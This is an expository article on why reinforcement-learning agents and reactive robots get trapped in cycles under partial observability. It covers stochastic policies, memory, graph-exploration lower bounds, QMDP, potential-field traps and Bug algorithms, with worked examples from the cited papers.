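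This is the grid where Loch and Singh's agent got stuck in a corner. Open cells in the top and bottom rows look the same to the agent. In the top row, east leads to the goal. From one of the bottom cells, the quick way is north, and east leads to a corner below the penalty cell. In all these cells, the learned policy goes east 60% of the time and north 36% of the time. It earned nearly twice the reward of the best deterministic policy, but closed only about a quarter of the gap between that policy's reward and the 0.12 per step earned with memory.

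In the queue problem, random choice spreads the load across servers, and there is no cycle to break. Half of all jobs are type 1, and each server is fastest at one type. The agent sees the next job's type but not how busy the servers are. If it always sends jobs to the fastest server for their type, the first server fills up and jobs get dropped. The learned policy sends about a quarter of the type 1 jobs to the third server, which is fastest at the rarest type. In the game, random choice makes the agent unpredictable. The evidence that learned randomness helps agents get unstuck therefore comes from only two of the four problems, both tiny.

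### McCallum's objection

McCallum had already argued in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 1994) that stochastic policies would not be enough. When many states look alike, a problem called aliasing, the policy decays into a random walk. Where a wrong action can do harm, taking it even some of the time may be too dangerous. And some tasks cannot tolerate the loss of efficiency, which McCallum describes as proportional to the amount of aliasing.

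The calculations above support the first point. If the corridor had 100 lookalike cells instead of three, some of them reversed, an agent flipping a fair coin would take 10,100 steps on average, while one that knew its position would need 100. "Proportional" understates the growth, because the time increases with the square of the corridor's length and doubles with every extra choice in the lock.

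Random choice can be dangerous as well as slow. Suppose a robot has to pass ten identical-looking junctions, and a wrong turn at any of them sends it down a flight of stairs. If it flips a fair coin at each junction, it gets through in one run out of 1,024 on average. The escape condition fails here because no action leads back up the stairs. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same turn at every junction, so if the junctions need different turns, the robot falls every time. The robot needs information about which junction it has reached, and McCallum's solution was to give the agent a memory of its recent steps.

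Random choice is therefore most useful where mistakes are cheap and reversible and only a few decisions are ambiguous.

### When the environment is unfamiliar

This problem can also arise without lookalike states. An agent can observe its surroundings completely and still not know what they mean, because it never met anything quite like them in training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this kind of ignorance has the same effect as a hidden state.

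The first example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can find their enclosure by reading a map or by peeking through windows until it sees otters. Peeking works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trains, so training favours the map. But it may misread maps in new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would have been the better habit, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

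Let D be everything the agent experienced in training, and let M be a possible world, meaning a full description of each action's effects and reward in every state. Many worlds are consistent with D, and P(M | D) is the probability of each one given D. Ghosh and colleagues define an "epistemic POMDP", where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty lies in the agent's knowledge. Each run starts by drawing a world M from P(M | D), and the agent acts in that world until the run ends. The hidden state is the pair (M, s), where s is the current state within M, and the agent observes only s.

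If the probabilities P(M | D) are right, a policy's average reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward in the unfamiliar environment, so the standard results on partial observability apply. The best policy usually needs memory, because earlier events in the run are evidence about M. The best memoryless policy is usually stochastic. But ordinary reinforcement learning treats the training environment as fully observed, where a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal.

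Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the resulting failure with pictures of clothes in ten categories. The agent guessed the category of one picture repeatedly until it was right or had made 20 guesses, losing a point for each wrong guess. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. On a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it had used all 20 guesses.

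Two variants of the original agent did as well as it did in training and better on new pictures. After a wrong first answer, one variant guessed at random and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely. Both did better because, under the task's rules, they lose fewer points after a wrong first guess. The original agent loses 20 points in total, while random guessing loses about 9 on average and working through the categories loses 9 at worst.

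An agent can rule out wrong guesses only if it remembers them. Ghosh and colleagues derived the best guessing probabilities for an agent without memory. If the agent chooses category y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is the right answer. If y is right with probability P(y), the overall average is the sum of P(y)/π(y) over all categories. With no time limit, the agent minimizes this sum by making π(y) proportional to the square root of P(y).

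Suppose a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent should guess "shirt" 75% of the time.

| Policy | Average guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | never right in one case out of ten |
| "Shirt" 50% of the time | 2 |
| "Shirt" 90% of the time, matching the odds | 2 |
| "Shirt" 75% of the time | 1.6 |
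| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 1.1 |

Matching the odds is no better here than flipping a fair coin. The agent guesses "coat" so rarely that it needs ten guesses on average when the picture shows a coat.

The best memoryless policy can even avoid every action that would be right if the agent knew which world it was in. Another of the paper's examples has two equally likely worlds. One action earns 1 in the first world and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns nothing. Without memory, the agent does best to take the third action forever. If it could remember a single result, it would try one of the risky actions and learn which to use from then on.

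### Why adding noise everywhere is not enough

A simple response is to train agents to act a little randomly in all situations. Many training methods already do this by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are. Ghosh and colleagues proved that such a bonus can produce the best memoryless policy for certain beliefs about the world but can also fail badly.

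Their counterexample is a tree of left-or-right choices. The agent starts at the top and always sees where it is. The goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom level, with equal probability, and every other place on the bottom level sends the agent back to the top. A deterministic agent without memory follows the same path on every pass. If it always goes left and the goal is on the right, it loops forever.

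The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the top of the tree and then continues in the same direction all the way down. It needs two passes on average, however deep the tree is. It doesn't need to remember the toss because its position in the tree shows which way it went, much as the mark beside the track did for the cart.

Randomness at lower levels increases the number of passes an agent needs. With 20 levels of choices, an agent that also takes a wrong turn 5% of the time at each level below the top needs about 5 passes on average, and with 100 levels it needs about 320. An agent that tosses a coin at every one of 20 levels needs more than a million. The amount of randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty in each state, as with the coin in the dim rooms.

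Ghosh and colleagues tried to do this with a method called LEEP, which trains four policies on different but overlapping random samples of the training levels. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one. When the four policies agree on an action, the combined policy mostly takes it, but when they disagree, which suggests that the training levels weren't enough to determine the best action, it spreads its choices across the actions they favor.

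LEEP was tested on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and compared with PPO, a standard method, trained with an entropy bonus. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on the full range of levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels to train on, PPO got worse on new levels as training went on and ended up below the random policy it had started from, which did not happen with LEEP. Four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less, and averaging the four policies' probabilities worked less well than taking the highest for each action.

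These experiments measured scores, not how often agents got stuck, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from breaking cycles. The picture-guessing experiment is more direct evidence of that. In that experiment, the variant that eliminates wrong answers has to remember which answers it has tried.

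## How much memory does it take to break the cycle?

Sometimes one bit of memory is enough. Peshkin and colleagues tested this with the cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point. In one version, the cart starts at the unloading end of a row of five locations, has to drive to the loading end, and gets a reward when it returns with a load. At the locations in between, it gets the same observation in both directions.

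A deterministic cart without memory can't complete the trip. At the location next to the loading point, it must always turn the same way. If it always turns towards the loading point, it goes back as soon as it leaves and moves between these two places forever. If it always turns away, it never loads. A cart that tosses a coin to choose its direction between the ends completes the trip in 32 moves on average, while the shortest trip takes 8.

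With one bit of memory, the cart can make the trip in nine steps, including one to flip the bit at the loading point. Combining each move with a memory setting would save that step, but the number of actions grows quickly as bits are added. With two moves and three bits, the cart would have 16 combined actions.

### Learning what to store

At the start of learning, the bit means nothing. The cart has to learn two habits together, flipping the bit to record something and acting differently depending on its value, because each is useless without the other.

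Peshkin and colleagues compared two ways of learning them. In Sarsa(1), the eligibility trace lasts for the whole trial, so the final outcome affects the estimates for every choice along the way. The other method, a version of the VAPS algorithm, counts how often the cart took each action in a trial and subtracts the number expected from its current probabilities. It then adjusts each action in proportion to the difference, so unlikely actions get most of the credit or blame.

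Each method had 50 runs of 1,000 trials. In most runs, both methods learned the nine-step trip and kept to it, though in a few they found it and later lost it. Both worked best when they learned from the outcome of the whole trial and gave little or no weight to the estimated value of the next observation, which aliasing makes unreliable.

The methods performed differently when the track had a second loading point and the cart was penalized for loading there. Even a cart with a good policy occasionally picks up the wrong load while exploring. Sarsa(1) then penalizes every choice on the trip, including the correct ones, whereas VAPS mostly penalizes the one unlikely mistake. VAPS consistently came close to the best policy and Sarsa(1) did not, although both had the same single bit of memory.

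### Fixed memory only postpones a cycle

The earlier recurrence argument also applies to a deterministic agent with a fixed amount of memory in a deterministic world. If the world has S states and the agent has M memory states, some combination of the two must recur within S × M steps, and the agent then repeats the same cycle.

Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of steps an agent can take before it must repeat itself. In a world of 1,000 states, an agent without memory repeats itself within 1,000 steps, and an agent with ten bits does so within 1,024,000. These are upper limits, and an agent that uses its memory badly may start repeating much sooner.

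The agent can still reach its goal before it repeats itself. If the designer knows the world and the starting state, and some sequence of actions reaches the goal, a controller that stores that sequence is enough. Building one agent that works in every world of a given size is harder, and computer scientists study this problem as graph exploration.

### How to trap any robot

In this problem, a robot moves through a network of rooms joined by corridors. The rooms have no names, but each room's exits are numbered. When the robot enters a room, it sees how many exits the room has and the number of the exit it came in by. The robot is deterministic, has K memory states, and must use every corridor at least once.

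*Graph Exploration By A Finite Automaton* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2004) proves that for every such robot, there is a network of at most K + 1 rooms that it never fully explores. The network can be planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing corridors, and no room needs more than three exits.

To build a trap, the designer first makes the robot's observations useless. Every room has exits 0, 1 and 2, and every corridor has the same number at both ends. All rooms then look alike, and the robot always enters a room through an exit with the number it just chose. Its memory therefore goes through the same sequence of states in any such network. Since it has only K states, the sequence must eventually repeat, and the designer can lay out the rooms to trap a robot that follows it.

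Take a robot with three memory states that uses exits 0, 1 and 2 in rotation. The trap has four rooms:

| Room | Exit 0 leads to | Exit 1 leads to | Exit 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | D | C |
| B | A | C | D |
| C | D | B | A |
| D | C | A | B |

If the robot starts in room A, ready to use exit 0, it goes to B, then C, then back to A. It is ready to use exit 0 again, so it goes round these three rooms forever and never enters D.

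This construction needs an extra step for robots that sometimes use the same exit number twice in a row. Such a robot goes down a corridor and comes straight back, so its moves do not form a simple ring. *An overview of space lower bounds for graph exploration via reduced automata* (Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and colleagues, 2005) removes these detours from the sequence, builds a network from what remains, and then attaches the detours as side branches. This version of the proof is simpler but gives a slightly larger trap, with up to K + 13 rooms.

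The K + 1 result implies that a robot needs at least n memory states, or log₂ n bits, to explore every network of up to n rooms. But each trap is designed for a particular robot. In the four rooms above, a robot with two memory states that alternates between exits 0 and 1 visits A, B, C and D in turn. It would find a goal in room D, but it never uses the corridors numbered 2, so it doesn't fully explore the network either. A designer can't build a trap for a robot that chooses exits at random, because its moves are unpredictable.

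### How much memory is enough?

A constant multiple of log n bits is also enough. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, describe how this follows from a result by Omer Reingold. The robot follows a sequence of instructions for which exit to take, counting from the one it came in by. The same sequence can work in every network of a given size. The robot doesn't have to store the long sequence, because Reingold found a way to compute each instruction with memory of order log n. The number of moves grows only polynomially with n.

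The amount of memory needed changes if we limit the network's diameter instead of its number of rooms. The diameter D is the largest number of corridors on a shortest route between any two rooms. Fraigniaud and colleagues showed that a robot needs on the order of D log d bits to explore every network with diameter D and at most d exits per room.

A depth-first search achieves this. The robot follows one branch until it reaches a depth limit, backs up to try the next branch, and raises the limit when it has tried them all. It only has to remember the exits that lead back to its starting room, a list of about D entries that take about log₂ d bits each.

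For the lower bound, Fraigniaud and colleagues added a tree of shortcuts to their trap. For a robot with K memory states and rooms with d exits, this reduces the trap's diameter to at most 4 log K + 2, where the logarithm has base d − 1. A robot with ten bits has 1,024 memory states, so with three exits per room, it has a trap with a diameter of at most 42. Ten bits are therefore not enough for all networks of that diameter, while the list used in depth-first search takes about 67 bits.

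The two answers are compatible because a network with a small diameter can have very many rooms. If every room leads to several new ones, the number of rooms n grows exponentially with the diameter D, so log n is of the same order as D log d. In a single row of 1,000 rooms, however, log₂ n is only about 10, while the list for a depth-first search can have 999 entries.

More memory also makes more networks explorable, but it is not clear that every small addition helps. Fraigniaud, Ilcinkas and Pelc (2007) proved in *Impact of memory size on graph exploration capability* that a polynomial increase in the number of memory states is enough to make additional networks explorable.

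### Leaving marks in the world

An agent can also store information outside itself, as the cart does if it keeps its bit as a mark beside the track. In graph exploration, the usual marks are pebbles that the agent can drop, recognise and pick up again.

Early work on pebbles dealt with mazes on a square grid, where the agent has a compass. Disser and colleagues recount that an agent with a fixed amount of memory can't explore every finite maze by itself or with one pebble, but can with two.

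In arbitrary networks, no fixed number of pebbles is enough. Disser and colleagues proved that an agent with a fixed amount of internal memory needs on the order of log log n pebbles in a network of n rooms. This grows very slowly, with log₂ log₂ n rising from about 4.3 for a million rooms to about 5.3 for a trillion.

So few pebbles are enough because each pebble's position can store many bits. A pebble in one of 1,024 places stores ten, provided the agent can visit those places in a fixed order. The agent first runs Reingold's method with very little memory, which takes it through a small part of the network. It then uses a few pebbles along this route as extra memory and runs the method again, reaching more rooms. Each round multiplies the available memory by a constant factor, so about log log n rounds bring it up to log n bits.

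An agent can also use a pebble to detect that it is going in circles. Fraigniaud and colleagues give the example of a robot in a ring of identical rooms. It can use every corridor by always going forwards, but it can't recognise a room it has already visited, so it can't determine when to stop. If it drops a pebble at the start, it can stop when it finds the pebble again.

Marks can replace internal memory altogether. In a method called the rotor-router, each room has a pointer to one of its exits. The agent leaves through that exit and moves the pointer to the next one. After the last exit, the pointer returns to the first.

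Suppose the five rooms from earlier have such pointers, all starting at the red door. In each room, the agent alternates between the red and blue doors, starting with red. It visits rooms 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This takes 15 moves, compared with an average of 24 for coin tossing.

With the rotor-router, the agent eventually reaches the goal as long as the goal remains reachable. If the agent wandered forever without reaching the goal, it would visit some room infinitely often, because there are finitely many rooms. The pointer there would send it through every exit infinitely often, so it would also visit every neighbouring room infinitely often. The same is true of their neighbours, and so on until the goal. The pointers and the agent's position together still eventually enter a cycle, but in a connected network with two-way corridors, that cycle includes every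 room.

In a network with m two-way corridors and diameter D, the agent visits every room within a number of steps proportional to m × D, whatever the pointers' starting positions, a bound discussed in *Time and space optimality of rotor-router graph exploration* (Menc, Pająk and Uznański, 2018). A room with d exits needs log₂ d bits, rounded up, to store its pointer. Fewer would not be enough, because an agent without memory needs d different observations in the room to use all d exits.

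In a row of n rooms, the rotor-router takes at most (n − 1)² steps. For 100 rooms this is 9,801, which is also the average for a random walk from one end to the other. The rotor-router never takes more than this, while a random walk may take much longer. Menc and colleagues also proved that larger marks would not improve the worst case. If an agent has no memory and doesn't know which exit it came in by, then for any method it uses, some numbering of the exits makes the row take at least (n − 1)² steps, even if each room can store unlimited information. In some other networks, any such method takes on the order of n³ steps.

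Marks can take much more memory in total than the agent would need internally. In a network of a million rooms with four exits each, the pointers take two million bits, while Reingold's method needs only some multiple of 20 bits. Using marks also requires the agent to be able to change its surroundings.

If someone can prepare the network in advance, the marks never have to change. *Graph Exploration by Automata* (Ilcinkas, 2004) describes a scheme with three colours. The designer picks a starting room and colours the other rooms red, blue or black in rotation according to their distance from it. Neighbouring rooms differ in distance by at most one, so the robot can tell from the colours whether it is moving closer to the starting room, further away or neither. A robot with a fixed number of memory states can then explore any finite network, but the designer needs to see the whole map first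 to colour the rooms.

### One bit on a rectangular grid

The worst cases above are deliberately confusing, and a regular world can require much less memory. *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (Amir, Rabinovich and Bruckstein, 2024) studies an agent that must repeatedly visit every cell of a rectangular grid. The agent has a compass and can see cells up to V steps away, which lets it detect nearby walls.

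An agent with no memory makes the same move every time it is in a given cell, so to patrol the grid it must follow a closed tour that visits each cell exactly once. In a 4 × 4 grid with V = 1, this is impossible. The four middle cells look alike, so the agent has to cross them all in the same direction, say north. This takes it to two neighbouring cells on the top edge, which also look alike. If it turns west in both, it enters the western cell from both the south and the east, so the tour visits that cell more than once. Turning east causes the same problem, and turning south sends the agent straight back.

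In general, an agent without memory that sees V steps ahead can patrol a two-dimensional grid only if at least one side is no longer than 2V + 1 cells. The number of regions the agent can tell apart must also be even, unless the grid is a single cell. An agent that sees one step ahead can patrol a corridor two cells wide and 100 cells long. To patrol a 10 × 10 room, an agent would have to see five steps ahead.

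With one bit of memory, seeing one step ahead is enough for a grid of any size and any number of dimensions, even if the agent doesn't know the size in advance. Amir and colleagues call this surprising because an agent in a d-dimensional grid must be able to move in 2d directions, but one bit allows only two different moves for each observation. Their method gets around this by using the walls. The agent gets different observations at different edges and corners, and a grid with more dimensions has more kinds of edges.

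### Why the content of memory matters

Memories with the same number of states can differ in usefulness. A clock, for example, is a memory that records only the number of steps modulo some period L. A period of 2 is enough in the two-state world, where the agent has to alternate between A and B.

*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example where a clock with a longer period can lead to less reward. An agent moves along an endless row of cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The sequence of correct actions never becomes periodic. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that remembers its history earns 10 in total. The table gives the highest reward for deterministic agents that know only the current observation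 and the time on a clock.

| Period of the clock | Highest total reward |
|---|---|
| 1 (no clock) | 4.02 |
| 2 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 7.48 |
| 4 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.81 |
| 6 | 7.48 |
| 7 | 9.34 |
| 8 | 8.49 |
| 9 | 9.61 |
| 10 | 8.81 |

An agent with a clock of period 4 has one more memory state than an agent with a clock of period 3, but it earns less because it can't reproduce the three-step pattern. An agent with a clock of period 6 can reproduce the pattern by going through it twice, so it must do at least as well as one with period 3. If the agent could choose how to use its four memory states, it could ignore one and match the agent with the three-state clock.

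An agent can learn to use a clock by keeping a separate table of Q-learning estimates for each phase. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a two-phase clock in a world with six states and two observations, where the best deterministic policy earns 2.633 without a clock and 6.793 with one. The result depended on how the agent explored. It learned the best policy with a clock under one pattern of exploration, but earned only 0.532 under the opposite pattern. When it explored by tossing a coin at every step, the two tables converged to the same values, so the clock made no difference and the agent earned 1.064.

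A clock is also useful only while the agent can tell something about the state of the world from the step number. The cart could use a clock of period 8, driving towards the loading point for four steps and back for four. But this takes three bits instead of one, and if a single move fails on the way out, the cart turns back one place too early and returns empty. A bit that changes only when the cart observes the loading point doesn't have this problem.

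### Getting stuck with a full belief state

Even an agent with an exact belief state can get stuck if it chooses its actions badly. Finding the best action for every belief is usually too hard, so practical systems often use shortcuts.

A well-known shortcut is QMDP, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It starts by solving the easier problem where the agent can see the state. This gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For a belief b, the agent then chooses the action with the highest average value:

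Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This approach accounts for the agent's present uncertainty but assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after one step, so the agent sees no benefit in giving up reward to gain information.

A small change to the tiger problem shows how this leads to a cycle. Suppose the agent gets 10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the door with the tiger and −1 for listening, and that it can also wait, which gives 0 and no information. At a belief of 0.5, opening either door has an expected immediate reward of −45. QMDP adds the same future value to every action, because it assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is on the next step. Waiting therefore has the highest value, since its immediate reward is 0 and the reward for listening is −1. Waiting changes neither the agent's belief nor the world, so the agent makes the same choice forever.

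A better policy is to listen until one door has had two more growls than the other, then open the door with fewer growls. This takes 2.7 listens on average and finds the reward 97% of the time, for an average gain of about 4 after subtracting the penalty for listening. QMDP would follow exactly this policy if it couldn't wait, but only because listening would then be the way to avoid the tiger with the smallest penalty.

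QMDP gives listening no credit for the information it provides, because it values a future belief b′ as a weighted average, Σₛ b′(s) V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s when the agent can see it. Listening may move the belief from 0.5 to 0.85 or 0.15, but these average out to 0.5, so the values QMDP assigns to them average out to its value for 0.5. The true value of a belief is higher near 0 and 1, where the agent knows which door to open, than in the middle, so an agent that plans with the true values can find listening worthwhile.

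The S × M limit does not apply to an agent with exact beliefs, because the number of possible beliefs can be infinite. The QMDP agent in this example still repeats itself from the first step.

QMDP works better when the agent gains information from moves it would make anyway. In the four-cell corridor with reliable moves, every move towards a possible goal rules out some of the cells where the agent might be, so a QMDP agent that starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 soon works out where it is and reaches the goal.

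Robots face the same choice between heading for the goal and finding out where they are. In *Acting Uncertainty*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996) formulated robot navigation as a POMDP. Computing the best policy is generally intractable, so they compared several heuristic strategies in simulation and on a real robot.

One way to repair QMDP is to measure the entropy of the belief, which is high when the agent is very unsure of the state. When the entropy is above some threshold, the agent takes the action it expects to lower the entropy most, and otherwise it follows QMDP. With a suitable threshold, the agent facing the two doors would start by listening, because waiting leaves the entropy unchanged. But if the threshold is too high, the agent goes on waiting, and if it is too low, the agent keeps listening long after it should have opened a door.

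## How do reactive robots get trapped, and what has freed them?

Many mobile robots of the 1980s steered by the potential-field method, in which an imaginary force pulls the robot toward the goal and others push it away from each obstacle. The robot moves in the direction of the sum of these forces. The method needs no planning and works well when obstacles are scattered.

*Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) describes the version run on CARMEL, a 125 kg robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The software divides the floor into 10 cm cells and gives each a score, which rises when the sensors detect something there. Each cell near the robot pushes it away with a force proportional to the cell's score and inversely proportional to the square of its distance. The goal pulls the robot with the same force at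 any distance.

### The trap, step by step

Consider the U-shaped wall again, with the goal beyond its closed end. Let the goal pull with a force of 1 and the back wall push with a force of 0.25/d² at a distance of d metres. (For simplicity, the side walls push only sideways.)

1. Outside the U, the pull is much stronger than any push, so the robot drives in.
2. Between the side walls, the two sideways pushes cancel on the centre line. If the robot drifts to one side, the nearer wall pushes it back.
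3. One metre from the back wall, the push is only 0.25 and the robot keeps going. At half a metre the push is 1, which cancels the pull.
4. If the robot overshoots to 0.4 metres, the push rises to 1.56 and drives it back. At 0.6 metres the push is 0.69, and the robot moves forward again.

The robot therefore stops half a metre from the wall, or keeps moving around that point if it can't stop. To get out, it would have to travel away from the goal for the whole length of the U, and the forces would push it back in at every point along the way.

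Koren and Borenstein list this cyclic behaviour first among four problems they consider inherent to the method. Another is that the robot may fail to pass through a doorway, because the pushes from the two sides of the frame add up to one push straight back. The other two are oscillation beside obstacles and oscillation in narrow passages.

### Oscillations have a different cause

A robot that sways from side to side in a corridor may look trapped, but its problem is delay. It turns away from one wall too late, swings too far and then turns away from the other wall too late. Koren and Borenstein derived a condition for steady motion alongside an obstacle:

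N × V × (τ + T) < 1

Here V is the robot's speed, τ is the response time of its steering motor and T is the sensing delay. N measures how sharply the commanded direction changes with distance to the obstacle, and is larger close to the obstacle. In the formula for corridors, the cube of the width must exceed an amount proportional to V(τ + T), so halving the speed lets the robot stay steady in a corridor about 21% narrower.

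In a test, the robot CARMEL adjusted smoothly to a bulge in the wall of a wide corridor, but in a narrow corridor, a bulge made it swing more and more widely until it collided. Sensor noise could not have caused this, because CARMEL's sonar was switched off and the obstacles were entered into its grid by hand.

Driving more slowly, sensing faster, or using a better steering rule can eliminate the oscillations. Koren and Borenstein switched to a rule that gave smooth motion with the same hardware and sampling time. But even a slow robot with instant sensors would still stop at the same point in the U. To handle traps, they had the software monitor the robot's path and call a route planner when it detected one.

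### Random pushes

The robot HARV swayed from side to side in tight spaces and had trouble with dead ends. Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, controlled it with motor schemas, small programs that each propose a velocity, and the robot followed the sum of those velocities. HARV swayed because each sonar scan took two to three seconds to collect and process, though it still reached its goal. Arkin expected faster processing to end the swaying, but not to solve the problem of dead ends.

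One of the schemas adds noise, a weak push in a random direction that lasts long enough to move a robot that has stopped. This helps where the balance of forces is unstable. A robot driving straight towards a goal behind a pillar stops where the goal's pull and the pillar's push cancel. If the noise moves the robot slightly sideways, the pillar pushes it further to that side, and it gets round.

In the U, the robot returns to the same place after a small step. With a random push of 0.3 in the example above, it can get no further than 0.6 metres from the back wall, because beyond that the net inward pull is stronger than 0.3. It never gets out, so the escape condition for random choice is not met. A stronger push could free the robot but would also disturb its steering everywhere else.

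Arkin relied on memory rather than noise to get the robot out of dead ends. If the robot misses a deadline, another program plans a new route, using a map built from sensor data during the run.

Sometimes it is better to stay. If a closed door blocks a corridor, HARV can move restlessly in front of it until someone opens it, and then drive on. Arkin compares this to a fly at a window. The robot behaves much as it does in the U, but staying can work here because the door may open.

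### Avoiding the past

In *Avoiding the Past*, Balch and Arkin (1993) gave the robot a memory of places it had visited and made those places repel it. If this repulsion builds up while the robot waits in the U, the forces cannot keep cancelling out there. The sensors may give the same readings, but the robot now responds differently because it has already been there. Balch and Arkin reported promising results in simulation and on real robots, and proposed the rule as a solution to dead ends.

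The rule resembles the penalty that Koenig and Simmons used to steer a learning agent towards actions it had tried less. But repelling a robot from places it has visited does not guarantee that it escapes. To leave a narrow dead end, the robot must go back the way it came, and its own trail repels it from that path. Whether it gets out depends on the strengths of the forces and how long the memory lasts.

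### Switching behaviour when progress stalls

*Case-Based Reactive Navigation* (Ram, Arkin and colleagues, 1997) describes ACBARR, a simulated robot that changes its steering when it seems stuck. ACBARR counts the steps it takes within a small square. Whenever it leaves the square, it restarts the count in a new one centred on itself. It also compares the distance it has travelled with the straight-line distance from start to goal, which can reveal a loop too wide for the square.

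If either measure gets too high, the program searches ten stored behaviours for the one that best matches the surroundings, excluding the one that just failed. One behaviour steers the robot through gaps between obstacles, and another makes it follow a wall. A third temporarily makes the goal repel the robot instead of attracting it, which is what a robot stuck in a U-shaped obstacle needs. The program draws the new settings at random from a range stored with the behaviour, then adjusts them at every step.

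Ram and colleagues tested switching and adjustment, separately and together, in a dead end. With neither, the robot stopped at a balance point and stayed there. With only one, it reached the goal by a wasteful route, and with both it took a fairly good route. The full system reached the goal in every test, but there is no proof that it always will.

They also ran it in 300 random worlds. Where obstacles covered half the area, a reactive robot tuned for sparse worlds took more than 1,125 steps on average, while ACBARR took roughly 40 to 95. But a reactive robot tuned for dense worlds took only about twice as many steps as the better version of ACBARR. Most of the first robot's disadvantage therefore came from unsuitable settings, which a designer can fix without adding memory.

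### Bug algorithms and their guarantee

Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, had already proved that a robot can escape every such trap by storing a few numbers. Their robot is a point on a flat plane. It knows its own position and the goal's, but detects an obstacle only by touching it. Their first algorithm, Bug1, works as follows:

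1. Go straight towards the goal. On hitting an obstacle, store the position of the hit.
2. Follow the obstacle's edge all the way round. Store the point closest to the goal, and keep track of the distance travelled since the hit and since that closest point.
3. Take the shorter way along the edge to the closest point, and start again from step 1. If the straight line to the goal leads into the same obstacle, stop, because the goal is unreachable.

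The robot leaves each obstacle from a point closer to the goal than the point where it hit it, and it hits the next obstacle closer still, so it never returns to an obstacle it has left. Only a finite number of obstacles can be in its way, so it eventually either reaches the goal or finds that the goal can't be reached. If the robot starts at distance D from the goal, its path is at most D plus one and a half times the total perimeter of the obstacles that lie at least partly within distance D of the goal.

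Bug2 leaves obstacles sooner. When it hits one, it always turns the same way and follows the edge until it reaches the line from start to goal at a point closer to the goal than where it hit, with the way ahead clear. In a maze-like obstacle it may pass the same stretch of wall several times, but the number of repeats is finite because each new hit is closer to the goal than the last.

For example, a U-shaped obstacle with thin walls, a 4-metre back and two 6-metre arms has a perimeter of 32 metres, counting both faces. The robot starts on the centre line outside the opening, and the goal is 20 metres away, beyond the back wall. Bug1 circles the whole obstacle, then follows the wall another 16 metres to the outer side of the back before leaving for the goal, so it travels 68 metres in total. Bug2 leaves the wall the first time it reaches that point and travels 36 metres. Lumelsky and Stepanov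 also proved that no algorithm with the same information, even a randomised one, can guarantee a path shorter than the distance from start to goal plus the perimeters of the obstacles.

This is consistent with the proof that every robot with a fixed number of memory states has a network it can't fully explore, because a position takes more digits to store in a larger world, so the memory still has to grow. The robot is also given its exact position, which real robots usually have to estimate. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) tested several Bug algorithms in hundreds of simulated indoor environments, and their performance dropped dramatically as sensor noise increased. A robot whose position estimate drifts may not recognise the point where it first hit the wall.

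| Method | What the robot remembers | Random choice | Guarantee in a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise schema | its current random direction | yes | none, and weak noise can never free it |
| Avoid-past | places it has visited | not needed | none |
| ACBARR | recent steps nearby, distance travelled, current behaviour and settings | yes | none |
| Bug1 | two positions and two distances | no | reaches any reachable goal if its position is exact |

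### What neural networks gain from memory

Neural networks let researchers change a robot's memory without changing much else in the system. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (Meijer, Pantic and colleagues, 2024) starts with a planner based on attraction and repulsion and adds a network that suggests a direction. The network takes in the goal's direction and distance and the distances to nearby surfaces. It learned in thousands of artificial worlds to predict the start of the shortest route. A feed-forward version uses only the current readings, while a recurrent version also carries an internal state from step to step.

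| Planner | Artificial world | Scan of a home | Scan of an apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction and repulsion only | 75% | 56% | 60% |
| With feed-forward network | 88% | 68% | 74% |
| With recurrent network | 91% | 68% | 72% |
| RRT*, which has the full map | 98% | 95% | 100% |

The percentages are success rates over 100 runs. Most of the improvement came from the network without memory. Many dead ends evidently look different enough from open routes for a robot to learn to avoid them from the current view alone.

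Memory did help in some places. The feed-forward network got stuck at the corner of a wall where two directions looked about equally good, whereas the recurrent network chose one and got past. But the recurrent network also got stuck in dead ends much larger than those in its training, and it had no advantage in the two scans of real rooms. Meijer and colleagues suggest that it had adapted too closely to the artificial worlds.

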